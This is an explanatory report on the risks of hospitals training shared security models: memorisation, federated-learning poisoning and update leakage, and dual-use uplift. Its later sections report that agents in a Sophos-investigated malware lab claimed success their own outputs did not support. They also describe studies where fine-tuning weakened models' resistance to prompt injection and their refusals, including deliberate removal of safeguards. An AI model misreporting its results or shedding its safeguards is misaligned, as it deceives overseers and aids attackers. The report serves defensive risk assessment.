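Rare records were the most vulnerable to memorisation. In one experiment, about 1% of 2,000 job applications came with a question whose answer was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could only memorise it. The model memorised these numbers far more when these applications were mixed with ordinary ones than when it trained on them alone. The ordinary applications kept the held-out error falling, so training continued, and each extra pass gave the model another chance to memorise the numbers. A hospital's unusual incident could be memorised in the same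 way, and the operator would still see a healthy error curve because common incidents determine its shape.

The evidence on model size is inconsistent. Larger models leaked more of their original training text in tests by Al Sahili and colleagues, while *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that smaller models were more likely than larger ones to leak the data they were fine-tuned on. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent pattern once they stopped each model at its lowest held-out error. They argue that a claim about size means little without the learning rate and the stopping rule. The hospitals should probably not count on a small model being safer.

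### Secrets that survive later training

Further training can make memorised data harder to extract without removing them. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* reports that an attack on StarCoder2-15B, a model for writing software, recovered 54.9% of a set of extractable training data. After the model was fine-tuned on other data, the attack recovered 23.5%.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether such hidden data can return. They trained six models, with about 0.1 to 4 billion parameters, on the email addresses of people at Enron, and then on unrelated text until fewer of the addresses could be recovered. An attacker who had the parameters but no private records then fine-tuned the models again. This raised the recovery rate by 6 to 21 percentage points, with the largest gain taking one model from 42% to 63%. The same fine-tuning left the rate at 13% in a matched model that had never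 been trained on the addresses, so the gain came from the earlier exposure.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers paired names with random strings, so account names built from staff names may be more at risk than random passwords. Explicit unlearning, which trains a model to suppress particular records, also blocked almost all of the gain. But the models still leaked 71% of the addresses after moderate unlearning and 32% after a stronger version. If the hospitals want to withdraw a report, unlearning is a poor substitute for retraining the model without it.

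In all of these experiments, the secrets came out of the finished model, and the attacker never touched the training data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore reject the idea that organisations can avoid the problem by sharing parameters instead of data, as in federated learning, because the parameters carry the memorised values. If the joint model has memorised a nurse's phone number, every hospital that receives the model has received the number too. (The updates that hospitals send during training can leak in other ways.)

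### Models trained on security data

The most relevant membership test in security targets models that predict whether code contains a vulnerability. If companies contributed private code to such a model, a successful test could reveal whose code it was trained on. In *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models*, Liao, Keung and colleagues (2025) trained three types of model and tested attackers who saw different parts of the models' output.

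| What the attacker saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | About 0.5 |
| The raw scores behind the answer | About 0.5 |
| The loss, a measure of how far the model was from the true answer | 0.47 to 0.78 |
| The raw scores and the loss together | 0.99 to 1.0 |

The result in the last row may be unreliable. The loss is calculated from the raw scores and the true answer, so an attacker who already has the scores learns from it only whether the model was right. That should not be enough to separate training code from new code almost perfectly, especially as the losses for the two groups overlapped heavily. The result may come from the way the experiment produced its outputs. The results for the loss alone, which range from no leak to a moderate one, are more believable. Also, 20,000 of the 22,000 code samples were synthetic, so the results might differ for company code.

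There seem to be no published membership tests on malware detectors. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) offers a rough way to estimate the risk by linking a classifier's leakage to the gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data. The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the classifier gets it right. If half of the records are members, the attack's success rate is 50% plus half the gap. For a detector that is 99.9% accurate on its training files and 97% accurate on new ones, that is about 51.5%, barely better than chance. However, this average can hide a few files that are very easy to identify, probably the unusual ones.

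Attackers may also learn something about the pool as a whole. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) describes an attack that uses a malware classifier trained on records of programs' behaviour to infer properties of the environment where those programs were tested. For the hospitals, a comparable leak might reveal which systems they run.

Researchers have begun to study the text that security teams write. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) examines memorisation in small language models fine-tuned for incident-response teams, and *CTIGuardian* (2025) proposes a way to reduce leakage from models fine-tuned on threat intelligence. The rates from Enron emails and planted phone numbers may not apply to this text, because incident reports contain many stock phrases, which a model can learn as shared patterns,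 and many arbitrary identifiers, which it can only memorise.

### Removing duplicates and names

Removing repeated records is the easiest defence. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that the sequences models memorised from Enron emails and a collection of chatbot conversations were often heavily duplicated. Its classifiers predicted which sequences a model would memorise, with AUCs between 0.93 and 0.999. An operator might use such a classifier to flag risky reports for review before training.

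The definition of a duplicate limits what removing duplicates can achieve. The same paper groups sequences whose five-token runs overlap by at least 80%. Two accounts of one attack by different writers would fall far below that threshold, although both might name the same hospital. Single copies can also leak. If the Enron rates held for incident reports, removing every duplicate would cut the recovery of details that had appeared five times from 94.4% to 44.8% in the model that leaked more.

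Redacting names removes the most obvious secrets, but a reader or a model may still infer them from the remaining text. For example, a report on "a children's hospital in [region] whose scanner supplier was breached in March" may identify the victim as surely as its name would. Segal and colleagues cite 2023 research in which attackers reconstructed redacted items from their context with high accuracy. The 13 email addresses that a model produced without having seen them are a small example of the same problem.

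Barbieri and colleagues found that masked logs stay useful only if each machine keeps the same substitute name throughout. But that consistency also lets a model link everything about a machine to one name, so an outsider who identifies the machine once can connect all of that information to it.

### Penalties during training

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues turned their memorisation score into a defence. They split the records in half, train a reference model on one half, and then train the model they intend to release on the other. Whenever the second model gives a token more probability than the reference does, by more than a threshold c, training adds a penalty:

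training loss = ordinary loss + w × max(0, score − c)

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. At w = 1, the penalty cancels the ordinary training signal for tokens above the threshold, so the model stops learning them. If every token of an L-token secret stays at or below the threshold, the secret can be at most e^(Lc) times as probable as under the reference. For a four-token name and c = 0.25, that is about 2.7 times.

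The method does not need anyone to mark which words are sensitive. In the experiment with rare random numbers, it removed most of the memorisation with almost no loss in the quality of the model's predictions. About a dozen other training methods, including common ways to prevent overfitting, mostly reduced quality more than they reduced memorisation. LoRA did well on the essays but not on the clinical cases. Its protection probably depends on the size of its add-on, since Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, found that larger add-ons memorised more of a set of drug-safety reports, though each increase in size added less.

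The released model learns from only half of the records, and the penalty increases its training computation by up to about a third. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. As with the blended models of Segal and colleagues, the protection fails for an incident reported in both halves. To prevent this, the operator would have to put all reports of an incident in the same half, which requires knowing which reports describe the same incident.

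### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, gave the strongest protection in Noor and colleagues' experiments. With ε = 5, the attacker recovered none of the planted secrets in 9,600 tests across four models, even those that appeared 50 times. Each model had 240 tests at that level of repetition, so its true recovery rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The attacker also recovered no secrets with ε = 3 or ε = 8 at the repetition levels tested.

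The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. It covers one training example, so a secret that appears in 50 examples has a combined ε of 250, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. The measured protection came from the noise and the cap on each example's influence, and a stronger attack might defeat it.

The protection greatly reduced the models' accuracy. The table shows their scores on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33%. Clipping means capping each example's influence without adding noise.

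| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping only | Differential privacy, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

Clipping alone involved almost no trade-off, but its protection was uneven. It cut the recovery rate on Gemma-2 from 88.1% to 40.8% for secrets that appeared ten times, but raised the rate on Gemma-3 from 61.7% to 83.3% for secrets that appeared 50 times.

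Noor and colleagues used the same training settings for all three methods to keep the comparison fair. An operator who chose settings to suit differential privacy might lose less accuracy. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who tried a range of privacy budgets with separate training settings, also found that differential privacy removed memorisation only when it lost most of the gains from fine-tuning.

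Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, from scratch with differential privacy, which protects the original training text but not data that someone adds later. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attacker recovered 45.8% of the secrets that appeared 50 times. The hospitals would gain little by starting from such a model unless they also fine-tuned it privately, and VaultGemma was the least accurate of the four models after private fine-tuning.

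### Filtering the output

An operator can instead limit what the model returns. Without changing the model, Liao and colleagues altered the raw scores and the loss before releasing them, hiding the highest score and adding random noise. At the highest noise level, the attacker's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 57.8%. Hiding values without adding noise helped much less.

The model's verdicts stayed the same because the system chose each one before it added the noise, but the noise can mislead users who rely on the scores. A hospital analyst with 500 alerts to check would want to start with those that have the highest confidence scores, and heavy noise would scramble that order. An operator could avoid misleading scores by returning only the verdicts, but the analyst would then have no scores to rank the alerts by.

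Output filters also protect a model only while the operator alone holds it, because anyone who has the parameters can run the model without the filter. To rely on a filter, the hospitals would have to use the detector as a remote service instead of installing a copy at each site, and every file or log they wanted to check would leave the hospital.

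## Federated learning in simulations and pilots

Federated learning keeps each hospital's records on site, so the operator can't inspect the training data to filter suspicious files, remove duplicates or check labels. It has to judge each hospital by the model updates the hospital sends.

### One round of training

At the start of a round, the operator sends every hospital the same model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own labelled records, often going through them several times, and ends up with slightly different parameters, which it sends to the operator's server. The server combines the ten sets into one joint model and sends it back to start the next round. *Federated Cyber Defense* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues, 2025), a study of ransomware detection, reports that an update is typically kilobytes or megabytes in size, far smaller than the logs.

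Most schemes combine the updates by federated averaging, which weights each hospital by the number of records it trained on:

joint value = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is the value that hospital k sends for a parameter, n_k is its number of records and n is the total. Suppose nine hospitals have 5,000 records each and the tenth reports 55,000. The total is 100,000, so the tenth hospital's weight is 55%. If the nine send 0.2 and the tenth sends 1.0, the joint value is 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 1.0 = 0.64. With equal weights it would be 0.28.

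These weights make sense if every record is equally useful and every hospital reports its record count honestly. The server never sees the records, so it can't check the counts. A hospital with 5,000 records could claim 55,000 and control more than half of the average. Equal weights would prevent this but undervalue a hospital that really had seen more attacks.

If each hospital goes through its data several times before each exchange, training takes fewer rounds. But when the hospitals' data differ, the extra passes let the ten copies of the model drift apart, and the average of very different models can be worse than any of them. Averaging also requires every hospital to record the same measurements in the same form. Ten hospitals with different security products would have to agree on a format before the first round, just as they would for a central pool.

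Some models, such as the random forests common in security, can't be averaged. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that each classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. Different questions have no meaningful average, so the server usually gathers all the participants' trees and combines their predictions by voting.

### Alone, federated or pooled

A hospital deciding whether to join needs to know how much better the joint model is than one trained only on its own records. The scheme's organizers also need to know how much accuracy they would lose by not pooling the records in one place. Few studies make both comparisons.

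In *Federated Cyber Defense*, Sherpa.ai tested its own platform on RanSAP, a public collection of recordings of how programs read from and write to a disk. The recordings came from four Windows 7 computers with different disks, and each computer served as one participant. The programs included seven ransomware families, such as WannaCry and Ryuk, and harmless software such as Excel and Firefox. The detector was a random forest that classified 30-second stretches of activity using five measurements, one of which was how random the written data looked, because encrypted data look random. Each computer supplied about 12,000 stretches for training.

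The four detectors trained alone were 90.5% to 93.0% accurate, the federated one 98.6% and the pooled one 99.9%. The paper describes the last two results as comparable, but the federated detector made 14 errors per 1,000 stretches and the pooled one made 1, against 70 to 95 for the detectors trained alone. The paper attributes the gap between federated and pooled training to its method, which saves time by exchanging data with the server only twice.

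These figures probably overstate the benefit to a hospital that only wants to protect its own machines. The test set combined stretches from all four computers, so each detector trained alone was judged mostly on computers it had never seen. The scores are weak evidence about new ransomware, because the test stretches were a random quarter of the data and stretches from a single run of a program could land in both the training set and the test set. The four computers also seem to have run the same programs, so no participant could learn from an attack that only another had seen, which is the hospitals' main reason for sharing.

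Intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic, has the opposite problem. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) simulated three participants with CICIDS2017, a standard collection of labelled traffic. Before the researchers attacked the training, one participant's model and the joint model both reached 99.96% accuracy on the shared test set, so federated learning couldn't show a benefit. *SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by Rashid and co-authors on Edge-IIoTset, a harder collection of industrial traffic, which found 92.49% accuracy for federated training and 93.92% for pooled training.

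None of these figures accounts for the noise that differential privacy requires. In *A Deployment-Oriented Privacy-Preserving CTI Framework*, Camalan and Celiktas added this noise in a prototype for classifying threat indicators, using five simulated organisations, synthetic data and one round of training. Their guarantee covered each organisation's whole contribution, the kind the hospitals would want. A simple model trained without noise was 77% accurate, and the federated versions with noise did much worse.

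| ε for each organisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5.3 | 30.5% |
| 3.4 | 30.5% |
| 2.5 | 69.3% |
| 2.0 | 60.5% |
| 1.7 | 41.5% |

About 70% of the records belonged to one class, so even the best of these models did no better than one that always predicted that class. Accuracy should fall as ε falls, but here it rose and then fell, probably because each figure depends on a single random draw of noise. With only five contributors, averaging removed little of that noise.

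The table below sets the comparisons side by side. The figures come from different data, so only the differences within a row mean anything.

| Study | Participants | Trained alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Federated Cyber Defense*, ransomware | 4 | 90.5% to 93.0% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Muallem and colleagues, network traffic | 3 | 99.96% | 99.96% | Not reported |
| Rashid and co-authors, industrial traffic | Not given | Not given | 92.49% | 93.92% |
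| Camalan and Celiktas, threat indicators, with noise | 5 | 77% (no noise) | 30.5% to 69.3% | Not reported |

### Dishonest participants

An earlier proof showed that one dishonest participant can force a weighted average to any value. Muallem and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, a compromised participant that labels some of its own attack data as harmless traffic and some of its harmless traffic as attacks. It knows nothing about the other participants or how the server combines the models.

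| Labels that the dishonest participant flipped | Accuracy of the joint model | Accuracy of the dishonest participant's own model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

In the single simulation that Muallem and colleagues ran, the joint model withstood the attack because it was a forest of decision trees that vote on the result. Each participant supplied 100 trees, and the two honest participants' 200 trees outvoted the rest. Muallem and colleagues expect that a model combined by averaging would be harmed, and they plan to test one.

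They also suggest that the server could use the last column to find the attacker by testing each participant's model on a trusted set of records. This would catch a clumsy attacker, but a hospital that wanted the detector to miss one ransomware group would flip only that group's labels. Even with a fifth of all labels flipped, the dishonest model was only 0.14 percentage points worse than before. The check also requires the server to see each participant's model separately, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

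Some research on federated intrusion detection does test dishonest participants. Muallem and colleagues mention an earlier defence, tested on CICIDS2017, that raised a poisoned model's accuracy from 84.3% to 97.1%. Two systems published in 2026 combine privacy with a defence against poisoning, and both used 20 simulated participants. Muallem and colleagues also cite a 2026 review by Bunko and co-authors as finding that research in this field assumes honest participants and doesn't test dishonest ones at all, which is a little too strong.

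The first, *PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026), is designed for industrial networks and has no central server. Participants add noise to their updates and record them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member can alter. Software then compares each participant's model with the joint model by how they represent the data internally, sorts the participants into two groups and leaves the suspicious group out of the average. In the tests, two, four or eight of the 20 participants were dishonest in every round.

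The second, SecureDyn-FL, encrypts the updates so that the server can add them up without reading them. A separate auditor tracks each participant's updates from round to round and rejects those that deviate. Soomro and colleagues tested it with up to 10 of the 20 participants acting dishonestly, on traffic from household devices that researchers had deliberately infected.

| System and data | Dishonest participants | Score without a defence | Score with the defence |
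|---|---|---|---|
| PenTiDef, office traffic, similar data for all | 8 of 20 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| PenTiDef, office traffic, uneven data | 8 of 20 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| PenTiDef, industrial traffic, uneven data | 8 of 20 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| SecureDyn-FL, similar data for all | 10 of 20 | 0.52 | 0.991 |
| SecureDyn-FL, uneven data | 10 of 20 | 0.761 | 0.967 |

The PenTiDef rows are for participants that flipped all their labels, and the SecureDyn-FL rows are for attacks meant to lower accuracy in general.

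I would trust the last column more than the one before it.

On office traffic with uneven data, the undefended model in PenTiDef's tests scored 0.36 with two dishonest participants, 0.46 with four and 0.41 with eight, although its score should fall as their number grows. Uneven data also hurt the undefended model badly in one study and helped it in the other. A gain over this weak baseline is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. PenTiDef's lead over two older defences was usually a few hundredths or less.

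Overall accuracy is a poor test because it can hide an attack on one class of traffic. Soomro and colleagues found that when attackers targeted one class and the data were uneven, the undefended model was still 94% accurate overall but classified only 1.5% of that class correctly. With the defence, it classified 99.5% of the class correctly.

Neither system was tested against the attacker hospitals should fear most, one who coordinates several participants. An intruder at a shared IT supplier could do this by controlling several hospitals' updates. Soomro and colleagues assume that dishonest participants don't work together, and Phan and colleagues list collusion and highly adaptive attacks among the things they have not yet assessed. SecureDyn-FL succeeded with half of the participants dishonest, but this does not contradict the proof that no rule can tolerate that many, because the proof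 concerns the worst possible attack and SecureDyn-FL was tested against only a few ordinary ones.

PenTiDef's noise lowered its scores by only about 0.01, a far better result than Camalan and Celiktas obtained. But the noise was small, and Phan and colleagues chose a type meant to protect the combined update. PenTiDef has to inspect each participant's update before the updates are combined, when only that participant's share of the noise protects it.

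### What an update reveals

Updates in federated learning can reveal private information, though introductions to the subject often treat them as harmless. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write in the background to their survey that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", but later cover attacks that recover such information. The joint model can also carry memorised values to everyone who receives it, but an update is more revealing because it comes from a single hospital.

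The concern that federated learning updates can reveal training data rests on a series of published attacks, which *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reviews from the defender's side. In the early attacks, the server followed the protocol but reconstructed images or text from the updates it received. These attacks worked best when an update reflected a single training step on a few records, and weakened as participants trained on more records at once or took more steps before sending an update.

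Later attacks assume a dishonest server that alters the model it sends to a chosen participant so that the participant's reply reveals more about their data. Some of these attacks worked despite secure aggregation. The strongest, SEER (2024), could recover one image from a batch of 512, and the altered model looked normal to the participant. Wang and Li write that the usual forms of differential privacy did not stop it.

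Wang and Li nevertheless conclude that such attacks "do not constitute a serious threat" to federated learning in practice. They argue that attacks that alter a model by hand leave visible traces, and that standard software would reject some of the altered models. SEER leaves few traces, but it depends on batch normalisation, which many newer models lack, and on participants that take one training step at a time. Its effect faded after as few as five rounds of ordinary training.

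They also built a detector that a participant can run before each round. In less than a second, it trains the received model for five steps on 128 of the participant's own records and looks for abnormal changes. In a test on an image model, one known attack produced readings many orders of magnitude above normal.

The argument is persuasive for known attacks on the systems those attacks were designed for, but it is less reassuring for the hospitals than the conclusion suggests. By Wang and Li's own reasoning, a server attacking a model without batch normalisation could still isolate a single record in about 37% of attempts, if the rest of the attack worked. At least one of five attempts would then succeed about 90% of the time. Their experiments used images, not security logs or incident reports, and a detector tuned to past attacks may miss new ones.

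What an attacker would gain depends on the model. Recovering a record from the ransomware detector would yield five averages of disk activity, which are not sensitive. Recovering text from a language model trained on incident reports could expose a victim. Participants training a forest send trees instead of the updates these attacks use, but the trees usually contain cut-off values taken from the participant's own data. A small hospital is more exposed than a large one because its updates combine fewer records. It could partly protect itself by taking more training steps before sending each update, but its copy of the model would then drift further from the others.

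Hospitals can also leak information when they look up indicators in a shared database, since a search for a particular criminal group's server suggests that an intrusion is under way. Camalan and Celiktas's prototype splits each query between two servers, which hides the entry a member wants as long as the servers don't cooperate. A batch of four lookups in two million entries took about 40 seconds and 16 megabytes.

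### Trials between banks

None of these security studies had two companies train a model together on live records. The ransomware study and PenTiDef each ran on a single computer. Soomro and colleagues cite earlier work that ran federated intrusion detection on small, cheap computers called Raspberry Pis, but that work tested the hardware, not cooperation between organisations. The closest evidence from the field comes from banks, which face a similar problem with fraud.

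Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, announced a federated trial with ten institutions, including HSBC and Deutsche Bank. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) of Google Cloud, Swift's technology partner, described the plan as a test environment with synthetic data. Swift (2025) reported the results in September 2025, and 13 institutions had taken part in its experiments by then. The joint model trained on ten million artificial transactions and was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

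The claim is hard to interpret. "Twice as effective" could mean a rise from 10% of frauds to 20%, or from 45% to 90%, and the announcement doesn't give the number of false alarms. It compares the joint model with a single institution's model, not with one trained on pooled data. Because the transactions were artificial, whoever generated them also decided what fraud would look like and how it would spread between banks. Swift is also reporting on its own project. It planned a second phase with real transactions to show the effect on real-world fraud, but no results from it seem to be public.

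Five banks in Singapore have taken a more direct route and begun to pool transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). If they publish their detection rates, the results would show what real pooled data can achieve, which the federated trials so far have not.

Even a clear success in detecting fraud might not carry over to detecting cyberattacks. Banks in the Swift network already exchange messages in a standard format, and a fraudulent payment often touches two of them, so each holds part of the evidence. Customers also tend to report stolen money, which gives the banks fairly reliable labels. Hospitals, by contrast, use different security products and may not notice an intrusion for months.

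### Old data and rare attacks

The benchmarks make federated detectors look better than they would on a hospital network. CICIDS2017 dates from 2017, and CIC-IDS2018, the office traffic in the PenTiDef tests, dates from 2018. The RanSAP computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2020. Muallem and colleagues cite research by Arp and co-authors, which found that security benchmarks tend to be cleaner than real networks and to change less, so tests overstate how well models would work in practice.

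Researchers also have to invent the participants and decide how to divide the data among them. Muallem and colleagues gave 60% of each type of attack to one participant and divided up the rest. In one of Soomro and colleagues' arrangements, half of the participants had only harmless traffic and the other half had only attacks. Real hospitals would differ in ways these rules don't capture, such as the age of their equipment or how carefully staff label alerts. RanSAP's division by computer is more natural, but it covers only four computers.

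The most misleading feature of these tests is their high share of attacks. Attacks made up 28.6% and 57.4% of the records in PenTiDef's two datasets and about half of those in Soomro and colleagues' main dataset. In the ransomware study, about 80% of the test segments came from ransomware, judging by the published scores. In WitFoo's records from real customers, attacks made up 0.11%.

Suppose the ten hospitals together check a million files a day, of which 100 are malicious. Their detector catches 99% of malicious files and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch 99 malicious files but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in eleven will be genuine. On a test set in which half the files were malicious, the same detector would look almost perfect, with 99.9% of its alerts genuine.

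Each hospital would have about 100 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, they would take one analyst more than eight hours. Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch one more file a day but would not reduce the false alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce them to about 100 a day across all ten hospitals, and roughly half of all alerts would then be genuine.

Few of the federated studies can show whether a detector meets that standard. Muallem and colleagues recorded no false alarms, but they tested only 8,736 records per participant. Even if all of those were harmless, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.03%, or more than 300 false alerts in a million files. Judging by the ransomware study's scores, its federated detector flagged about 4% of harmless stretches of activity. At that rate, checking a computer every 30 seconds would produce about 115 false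 alarms a day. Ordinary use would probably trigger fewer, because the harmless programs in the test included tools for encrypting, compressing and securely deleting files, which behave much like ransomware. But hospitals use such tools too, and they would soon turn off a detector that blocked their nightly backups.

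## Tests of whether defensive training also helps attackers

A model that the hospitals train on their pooled data could also help attackers, an effect called dual-use uplift, in three ways. Incident reports describe how intruders got in, so a language model trained on them may learn to attack. Fine-tuning may weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who obtains a detector can also test malware against it until some goes undetected.

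How defensive training might help attackers depends on the system's design. A classifier doesn't answer questions, so the main concern is that attackers will test malware against it. Fine-tuning a language model on incident reports risks weakening its refusals and leaking what the reports say. Retrieval-augmented generation doesn't change the model's parameters, so its refusals stay intact, but anyone who can query the stored reports may still learn what they say.

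### Security knowledge after fine-tuning

In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven openly available language models on 54,928 pairs of security instructions and responses drawn from standards, research papers, vulnerability records and security competitions. About 35% of the pairs concern malware and 25% concern phishing and similar deception. The researchers deliberately included harmful material, such as malware code, to see how models would react to it.

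Each model was tested for security knowledge and resistance to manipulation before and after fine-tuning. The knowledge test was CyberMetric, a set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions. Resistance was measured with a separate set of attacks and scored from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). The table shows the scores for prompt injection, in which crafted text makes a model ignore its instructions.

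| Model | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | Resistance to prompt injection before | Resistance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 4.8% | 19.2% | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 88.9% | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.1% | 66.1% | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.0% | 50.8% | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% | 88.5% | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.3% | 59.8% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
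| Llama 2 70B | 66.1% | 74.8% | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5%, the study's headline figure for knowledge, on a shorter version of the test with 80 questions. With so few questions, the true figure could be between about 85% and 97%. On the full set, the seven models gained 14 percentage points on average.

Some of that gain may be unrelated to security. Phi 3 Mini scored 4.8% before fine-tuning, well below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The scoring software probably couldn't read the format of the model's answers, and training on thousands of consistently formatted answers would help correct this.

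Knowing the answers to exam questions is also very different from being able to break into a network, and ElZemity and colleagues did not have their models attack anything. The result makes it plausible that training on security data teaches models attack skills, but the evidence is indirect.

### Refusals after fine-tuning

ElZemity and colleagues tested the safety of language models before and after fine-tuning. They used 275 attacks, made by applying 11 strengthening techniques to an attack on each of 25 weaknesses that language models can have. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacks and GPT-4o judged the answers. Every model did worse after fine-tuning in every category. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score for protecting sensitive information fell from 0.90 to 0.25.

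Many of these scores measure how easily someone can manipulate a model, not how much the model would help a criminal. Low resistance to prompt injection would mainly hurt the hospitals, since attackers can write text into the logs that an assistant reads. In the category closest to refusals, which covers bias, toxicity, illegal activity, graphic content and personal safety, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.93 to 0.20.

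ElZemity and colleagues trained on harmful and harmless entries together and acknowledge that they can't say how much each contributed. Other research suggests that harmless data alone would have done some damage. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on 14,624 everyday questions and answers from each of two public datasets, leaving out everything about safety. They sent the models 440 requests that a model ought to refuse. In every case, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more of them than the originals.

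To find out why training weakened refusals, Fraser and colleagues trained one model on its own answers to the same questions. Its refusals weakened much less, so unfamiliar content seems to do more damage than the training process itself. Incident reports would be unfamiliar to most models. Fraser and colleagues also cite earlier work in which examples formatted as lists were among the most damaging, and a hospital's instructions for responding to an attack are mostly lists.

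The same experiments suggest that safety scores are imprecise. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests after one run and 82% after another.

A swing of nine points could explain many of the smaller gaps between the fine-tuned models in the table, but not a fall from 0.95 to 0.15, even allowing for the different scales. ElZemity and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger models lose more of their safety, but they give one score per model and category, and the worst result came from a model with 8 billion parameters, not the one with 70 billion. The hospitals shouldn't choose a model by size on this evidence. They should fine-tune their own candidate several times and look at the worst result.

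Counting fulfilled requests can also overstate harm, because some of the answers are harmless. Fraser and colleagues found that a model's answer to one hateful prompt was essentially harmless, though the automatic judge had counted it as compliance. Security questions are even harder to judge, because an analyst and a criminal may use identical words to ask how a piece of ransomware spreads. A model that refused everything suspicious would therefore be useless to hospitals.

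Existing methods for protecting refusals don't generalise well. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested representative attacks and defences under the same conditions. They confirmed that fine-tuning on purely harmless examples can weaken safety. Defences designed for one stage (before, during or after fine-tuning) rarely worked against attacks at another, and the results depended on the model. Security data are probably a harder case than most, because the operator wants the model to learn about attacks but still refuse to carry them out.

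How much an attacker gains from weaker refusals depends on what other models the attacker could use. Fraser and colleagues recount an experiment in which deliberate fine-tuning cheaply cut the share of unsafe requests that open models refused from 100% to about 1%. An attacker can do the same to any open model the hospitals start from, so refusals that the hospitals weaken by accident give the attacker almost nothing extra. The concern is more serious if the hospitals fine-tune a stronger model through its maker's service, because the maker's safeguards might be the main thing preventing the attacker from using that model's skills. Those safeguards can also fail, since other researchers removed GPT-4's with 340 fine-tuning examples.

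### Testing malware against a detector

Attackers already use defenders' products to improve their malware. The June 2026 case in GAO's assessment appears to be a case the security company Sophos investigated, because the details match and Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) appeared on 2 June. According to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, the attacker set up separate test machines for Sophos and CrowdStrike products, and a control machine with no such protection. AI agents read published security research, chose techniques, tried them in the lab and reported the results. People reviewed the results and directed the next round. Sophos linked the work to known ransomware and data theft.

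The agents reported many failures at first and almost universal success after several rounds. Sophos found that the recorded output did not clearly support the claim of success, and could not explain the discrepancy. The case is good evidence that attackers use AI to help them test against detectors, but not of how well this works. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI reduced weeks of manual work to days. Sophos sells one of the products involved, so it has some interest in making the threat sound serious and its product sound hard to beat.

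An attacker with a private copy of a detector can test malware against it without alerting the defenders. Suppose the hospitals' detector catches 99% of the variants of some malicious program, and that each variant's chances are independent. On a live network, the first attempt would almost certainly raise an alarm. On their own machine, the attacker would need 100 attempts on average to find a variant that passes, and nobody at the hospitals would know about the failures. Variants of one program have a lot in common, so the real number could be far higher, but software agents can keep trying.

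Sophos noticed this attacker because one of the test machines had registered with its service as if it belonged to a customer, so Sophos received the alerts. This is a reason to run the hospitals' detector as a remote service, where the operator can watch for someone submitting hundreds of similar files, although the files would then have to leave the hospital. If each hospital keeps its own copy, a thief who steals one can test files against it in private.

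The products in the June case were commercially available and the techniques came from public research, so the attacker needed nothing from a private pool. A detector used by only ten hospitals would be harder to get, but it would also be more useful to steal for anyone who wanted to attack those hospitals, because anything that evaded it would go undetected by it at all ten.

### How strong general models already are

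Pooled data can't add much attack skill if attackers can get better skills elsewhere, and general models have improved quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for a much harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

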